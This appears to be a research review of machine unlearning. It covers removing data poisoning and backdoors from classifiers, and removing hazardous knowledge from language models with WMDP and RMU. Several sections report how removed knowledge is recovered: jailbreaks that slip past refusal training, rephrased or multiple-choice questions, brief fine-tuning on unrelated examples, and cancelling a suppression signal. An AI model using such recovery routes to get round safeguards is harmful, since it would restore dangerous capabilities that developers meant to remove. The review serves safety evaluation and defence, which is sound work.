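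Unlearning methods that use less computing than retraining can fail even with a complete list of the poisoned examples. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight methods that list and up to a tenth of the computing used in the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model they trained to judge film reviews. None of the methods matched retraining across the attacks.

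A method that dealt with one attack often failed against another. When the attacker wanted to lower overall accuracy, continued training raised the image classifier's accuracy from 81.7 to 87.7 per cent, close to the 89.2 per cent for retraining. Running training in reverse on the poisoned examples reduced the classifier to guessing in the same attack. Continued training usually failed against attacks aimed at particular images. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark that also assumes a complete list, found that success varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting.

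Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a harmless poison that serves only as a tracer. They add faint random noise to some training images and record it. Training leaves a slight correlation between that noise and how the model responds to small changes in those images. Successful unlearning should remove the correlation, but none of the eight methods removed it completely. Most had looked successful on the standard test, which uses the model's error on an image to infer whether the image was in the training data.

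They offer two explanations. Poisoned examples may move the model further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so a small computing budget is not enough to bring it back. The poison may also move the model in a direction that clean data hardly affects, so further training on clean data can't reverse the shift. Their evidence for both comes from linear and logistic regression, so it is only suggestive for deep networks.

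One result is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that continued training is almost as good as retraining, even against Witches' Brew. The computing budget may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues followed the 2024 protocol, which on CIFAR-10 lets continued training run for a quarter as many steps as the original training, while Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed a tenth. If the budget is the reason, continued training works but saves less computation than its users hope.

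### Later corrective methods

Methods published since then do better when the list is incomplete. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) modified SSD for poison removal and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 points, though the method is still designed specifically for poisoned data.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain why specialised unlearning methods fail outside the settings they were designed for. Besides the fraction of bad examples that has been identified, they consider regularity, meaning how much the bad examples have in common. Poisoned images all share a trigger and a label, so a model can relearn the rule from a few of them and apply it to every image with the trigger. When images are mislabelled at random, there is no shared rule to relearn, so the model learns wrong answers for the few left in the retain set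 but the damage doesn't spread. Retraining on a partly cleaned dataset is therefore most dangerous when the corruption is regular.

REM adds spare neurons to the trained network. It uses the identified examples to push the corruption out of the original neurons, then trains on the full dataset to restore the lost accuracy. During this training, the identified examples all pass through one shared path in the spare neurons, which is meant to draw the corruption there. The developer then deletes the spare neurons.

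Schoepf and colleagues scored each method by multiplying its accuracy on clean test images by its accuracy on corrupted images, judged by their correct labels. They averaged the scores over three kinds of corruption and over cases where between 10 and 100 per cent of the corrupted data had been identified. On CIFAR-10, REM scored 73.4, retraining 48.5, Potion 36.2 and the unmodified model 31.7. REM also matched retraining's accuracy on clean images, so it avoids SSD's main drawback. However, the poison was the simple patch from the 2024 experiments, and the frequency trigger would be a harder test.

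In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) do not use the original training data. They make a small set of new examples with the same kind of corruption, train the damaged model further on them and record how its weights change. They then move the original weights in the opposite direction, which should weaken the corruption. This nearly eliminated backdoors in an extensively pretrained image model. For mislabelled data, it recovered about 69 per cent of the lost accuracy on average, but only 35 per cent in networks trained from scratch. The developer has to know the corruption well enough to imitate it, whereas Goel and colleagues wanted methods that work when its nature is unknown.

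Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* that their method can correct a model when only 10 per cent of the corrupted data has been identified. The method resets selected weights and then trains on the retain set until the model settles. By Schoepf and colleagues' reasoning, this training could restore a backdoor, so the result may not hold for every kind of corruption.

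None of these corrective methods comes with a certificate. The evidence for them comes from experiments, mostly on small images, against attacks that the researchers chose. Pawelczyk and colleagues call for either better evaluations or provable guarantees. Goel and colleagues ask for proofs that guarantee corrected accuracy and retain accuracy, rather than indistinguishability from a retrained model. Such a proof might show, for example, that a developer who has found a tenth of the poisoned examples can restore correct answers on 90 per cent of images with the trigger. It would need an assumption about how the undiscovered examples resemble those already found, and Goel and colleagues leave open how large and how representative the discovered sample must be.

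## Dangerous knowledge in language models: testing, relearning and recombination

A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model has even less information to work with than one who has found a tenth of the poisoned images, because there is no set of bad examples to complete.

The case for trying anyway is that nobody can talk a model into sharing something it doesn't know. Developers usually make chatbots safe by training them to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get round the refusal. Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and their co-authors made a similar argument in 2024 when they released WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also released RMU, a method that trains a model to produce meaningless internal signals when it reads hazardous text.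 RMU lowered models' scores on the biology and cybersecurity questions while leaving most of their general ability intact. The researchers suggested that developers could offer the original model only to approved users with a legitimate need.

The main reply is *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which Sanyal wrote with 18 co-authors. They distinguish removing data from controlling what a model can do. They consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because the developer can identify the records. General knowledge is harder to remove because it appears in many documents. Knowledge whose danger depends on who is asking is harder still, as is an ability that arises from several skills together and that the model did not learn from any particular example. They conclude that unlearning is "one component in a broader safety framework, not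 a complete solution".

### Hidden or removed

Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning by fine-tuning, a short round of further training, typically hides an ability and leaves the mechanisms behind it largely unchanged. They cite a 2023 study of fine-tuning on artificial tasks, co-written by two of the group's 19 members, Robert Kirk and David Krueger. They also cite Andy Arditi's finding that much of RMU's effect comes from noise that enters the model's internal signals when the model detects a harmful context. The knowledge may therefore still be there.

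Sanyal had co-written a related study in 2024. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, invented an artificial language in which each request combines a task with a subject. "Design" is harmless when the subject is a bicycle and harmful when it is a bomb. They trained small models to carry out all such requests, then applied three safety methods. The one they call unlearning minimises

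(loss on the preferred answer) − γ · (loss on the harmful answer).

For an unsafe request, the preferred answer is a blank, so the model learns both to refuse and to move away from the harmful answer. The number γ sets how much weight moving away from the harmful answer gets.

Jain and colleagues then subtracted the old weights from the new ones to see what the safety training had added. The added weights had almost no effect on safe requests. On unsafe requests, they produced a signal in directions that the old weights could hardly produce. This signal separated unsafe requests from safe ones and led the model to refuse. Successful jailbreaks produced internal signals much like those of safe requests, so the added weights barely acted on them and the model carried out the harmful task. Against one of the other two safety methods, jailbreaks worked between 31.5 and 97.2 per cent of the time,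 depending on their type.

This supports the masking claim for training that teaches a model to refuse. It is weaker evidence about removing knowledge, because the "unlearning" here rewards refusal and Jain and colleagues ran it only on artificial data. To check real language models, they compared Llama models with Meta's safety-trained versions. Unlearning was also harder to attack than simple training on refusals.

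In a more direct test in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* examined publicly available models from which researchers had tried to remove cybersecurity knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. The following figures come from a Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing on WMDP's four-option questions. Shone and Dunlap then ignored the option letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

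The models hid the knowledge in two ways. In some, cybersecurity text set off a disturbance that scrambled the rest of the computation. The methods with the best ordinary test results worked this way. Other models seemed to compute the answer and then suppress it in the last few layers. For two methods, cancelling a single shift in the internal signals raised the share of questions on which the right answer came first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent, which would be hard to explain if the knowledge had gone. The nine models that passed the probability test may have lost more of the knowledge or hidden it better.

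### What a passed test shows

A low score on dangerous questions is therefore poor evidence of safety. Barez and colleagues call for tests in which someone tries to recover the knowledge, and cite the Interclass Confusion paper as an early call for such tests.

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, ran such a test at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft. Microsoft Research presented the results in a November blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). The team trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model couldn't have learned about them anywhere else. The team then applied six unlearning methods.

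Two of the methods only add material to the prompt, without changing the weights. Their forgetting scores fell almost to zero as the number of authors to forget rose from 2 to 20, so Gupta and colleagues left them out of the recovery test. To test the other four, which change the weights, they had a second language model rewrite 40 questions about two forgotten authors in eight styles and revise the attempts that failed. A third model judged whether the answers revealed the information.

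| Method | What the training does | Standard forgetting score (1 is best) | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Makes the forgotten answers less likely than in the original model | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | Uses a simplified version of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | Also rewards plausible alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | Redirects the internal signals for the forgotten text | 0.765 | 84.3% |
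| No unlearning | | | 87.5% |

The standard score measures how closely a model's behaviour on the forgotten questions resembles that of a model never trained on them. Three of the four methods scored very well, yet their recovery rates were only 12 to 15 points below the rate for a model with no unlearning.

The exact rates are less certain than they look. The judge counted an answer as a leak if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person checked ten answers and found that the judge was right about seven. In two of the other three, it had counted a false answer as a leak. Gupta and colleagues also give no recovery rate for a model that was never trained on the two authors, which would show how many of the recoveries are guesses. The comparison with the model that had no unlearning is more dependable, because the same judge marked both. The knowledge tested was harmless and invented.

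Recovery rates varied a good deal with the style of the question. Multiple-choice versions had the lowest rates for every method, between 45 and 70 per cent. Simply translating the questions into seven other languages produced leaks in only 33 of 1,116 answers, though by a different measure. The multiple-choice result is a concern for tests that use WMDP, because they rely mainly on that format. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that the format may conceal what a model would write freely.

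Recovery tests can also overstate what a model still knows. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that these tests often put new information into the model, which makes it hard to tell what the model already knew from what the test taught it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds no standard way to tell suppression from real forgetting, and no standard benchmark with an attacker who has the model's weights and adapts to the unlearning method.

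### Relearning

The argument about relearning is supported by more experiments than any other in the open-problems preprint. Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which a little further training restored removed knowledge, sometimes with harmless, unrelated data. In one of these, from 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model that had undergone RMU by training it on only ten unrelated examples. Such results matter most for models whose weights anyone can download, and for companies that let customers fine-tune their models.

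In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger devised a test to distinguish facts a model had kept after unlearning from facts it had relearned. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then asked about others that nobody could work out from the first group. Accuracy returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网. The fine-tuning could not have taught the models the second group of facts, so they must still have held them.

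In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (ICML 2026), Xiaoyu Xu and colleagues also report that language models can seem to have forgotten something by the usual measures and then regain it after minimal fine-tuning.

*Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, November 2026), Sanyal's ninth paper on unlearning, helps to explain how this can happen. It studies the features inside a model, the patterns it extracts from its input before the last layer turns them into an answer. Suppose a retrained model represents some input by a feature of size 1 and multiplies it by a weight of 2, while an unlearned model has a feature of size 2 and a weight of 1. Both give the answer 2, so no test of their answers on that input can distinguish them. But a training step changes each weight in proportion to the feature, and the feature then multiplies that change again. A step that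 moves the first model's answer to 2.1 moves the second model's to 2.4.

Dolgova and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two models agree on a set of examples but represent those examples differently in the relevant sense, a single training step on the last layer can make the models disagree.

They also prove that unlearning sometimes requires a model to learn something new. In their small theoretical model, a network trained on the full dataset learns an easy shortcut, because a second, less obvious pattern cancels out across the data. Deleting a tiny group of examples ends the cancellation, and a network retrained on the rest learns the second pattern and almost entirely drops the shortcut. One common unlearning method trains the network on the deleted examples with random labels. If those examples are 1 per cent of the data, the network ends up with the shortcut about 50 times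 as strong as the second pattern. Running training in reverse on the deleted examples reaches the right balance, but it can take almost as long as retraining.

In one experiment, they removed 20 of the 100 classes from CIFAR-100 and applied eight unlearning methods to an image classifier. They then gave each model a new last layer, trained on the retained images plus half of the forgotten ones. Models whose features differed more from those of a retrained model generally also differed more from it in accuracy on the forgotten images, sometimes scoring higher and sometimes lower. The mismatch could also make a model less useful. When they trained a new last layer to recognise flowers, the retrained model reached 90.3 per cent accuracy, and the unlearned ones between 75.5 and 89.7 per cent. The best unlearned model came from a method that had barely changed the original features, so it had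 lost little usefulness but had also removed little.

These results come from image classifiers, so they do not show how easily a language model relearns dangerous facts. But they connect Sanyal to the argument more closely than being one of 19 authors does. Sanyal also co-authored the 2024 study of safety training, and in both papers good behaviour on ordinary tests conceals something that matters later.

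### Recombination and dual-use knowledge

Even a complete and permanent deletion might not be enough, because a model could rebuild the ability from its remaining knowledge, and a deletion certificate does not protect against that. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that has lost its knowledge of a particular chemical synthesis but still knows ordinary chemistry, and finds another route to a harmful substance. Similarly, a model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits might reconstruct them from basic programming knowledge.

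They offer no experiment for this. They write that, after unlearning, models may develop synthesis routes that are harder to detect. They call this an observation but describe no case of it. The logic is still sound, and it should apply more strongly to models that reason better.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a study of encyclopaedic facts, provides some evidence for the principle. It found that a model can often infer a seemingly forgotten fact from related knowledge, even knowledge it holds with low confidence. For instance, a model that no longer states someone's nationality might still work it out from where the person was born and held office. But inferring one missing fact is much easier than designing a weapon, which takes many steps, so the study does not show how far recombination can go.

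Part of the dual-use problem is that removing dangerous knowledge also removes its benefits. Security staff, for example, need detailed information about vulnerabilities to fix them. Offering the original model to approved users, as the WMDP team suggested, would keep that benefit, but someone would have to guard the original and decide whom to approve. Barez and colleagues also think that dual-use knowledge needs sophisticated access control.

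They also worry that a model that has lost its understanding of security flaws may fail to notice them in new settings, including in code it writes itself. This is again an argument from examples, although a 2023 experiment by Shayne Longpre and colleagues found a similar effect. Models they pretrained on text heavily filtered for toxic language produced less of it, but were also worse at recognising it. A developer could have a separate model, with its knowledge intact, check the unlearned model's work. That would help catch the flaws it misses, but would keep the dangerous knowledge in another system.

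### Methods that are harder to undo

Most of the failures above involve methods that make fairly small changes to an already trained model. More thorough methods exist, and some of the evidence for them is good.

Tamper-resistant unlearning trains a model against simulated attempts to bring the knowledge back. Barez and colleagues find that such methods greatly reduce efficiency, stability and performance on harmless tasks. The Anthropic study included TAR, one of the best known of these methods. According to 凤凰网, TAR was among the methods that suppress the answer near the end of the computation, by amplifying some always-active neurons by as much as several hundred times. So a method designed to resist retraining can still leave the knowledge in place.

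In 2025, Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and colleagues, including Krueger, found that unlearned image classifiers could go from about 50 per cent accuracy on forgotten examples to nearly 100 per cent after further training on the retain set alone. A model retrained from scratch stayed at about 50 per cent. Unlearned models resisted this recovery better if their weights had moved further from the original ones, so the team designed methods that push the weights further away.

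Distillation goes further by replacing the model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues train a new model to imitate the answers of an unlearned one. The new model learns the behaviour but not the hidden knowledge. To save computing, it can start as a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting was as hard to undo as retraining with perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 per cent as much computing. For a large model, that would still be very expensive.

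The best results come from leaving the material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. This was more than ten times better than existing methods applied after training, and the team found no loss in unrelated abilities. Casper, Kirk and Yarin Gal co-wrote both this paper and the open-problems preprint.

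This strongly supports the original idea that a model is safer if it lacks the knowledge. It supports unlearning much less strongly, since filtering has to happen before training and can't help a model that already exists. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or a search tool found it, which no deletion method can prevent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other defences.
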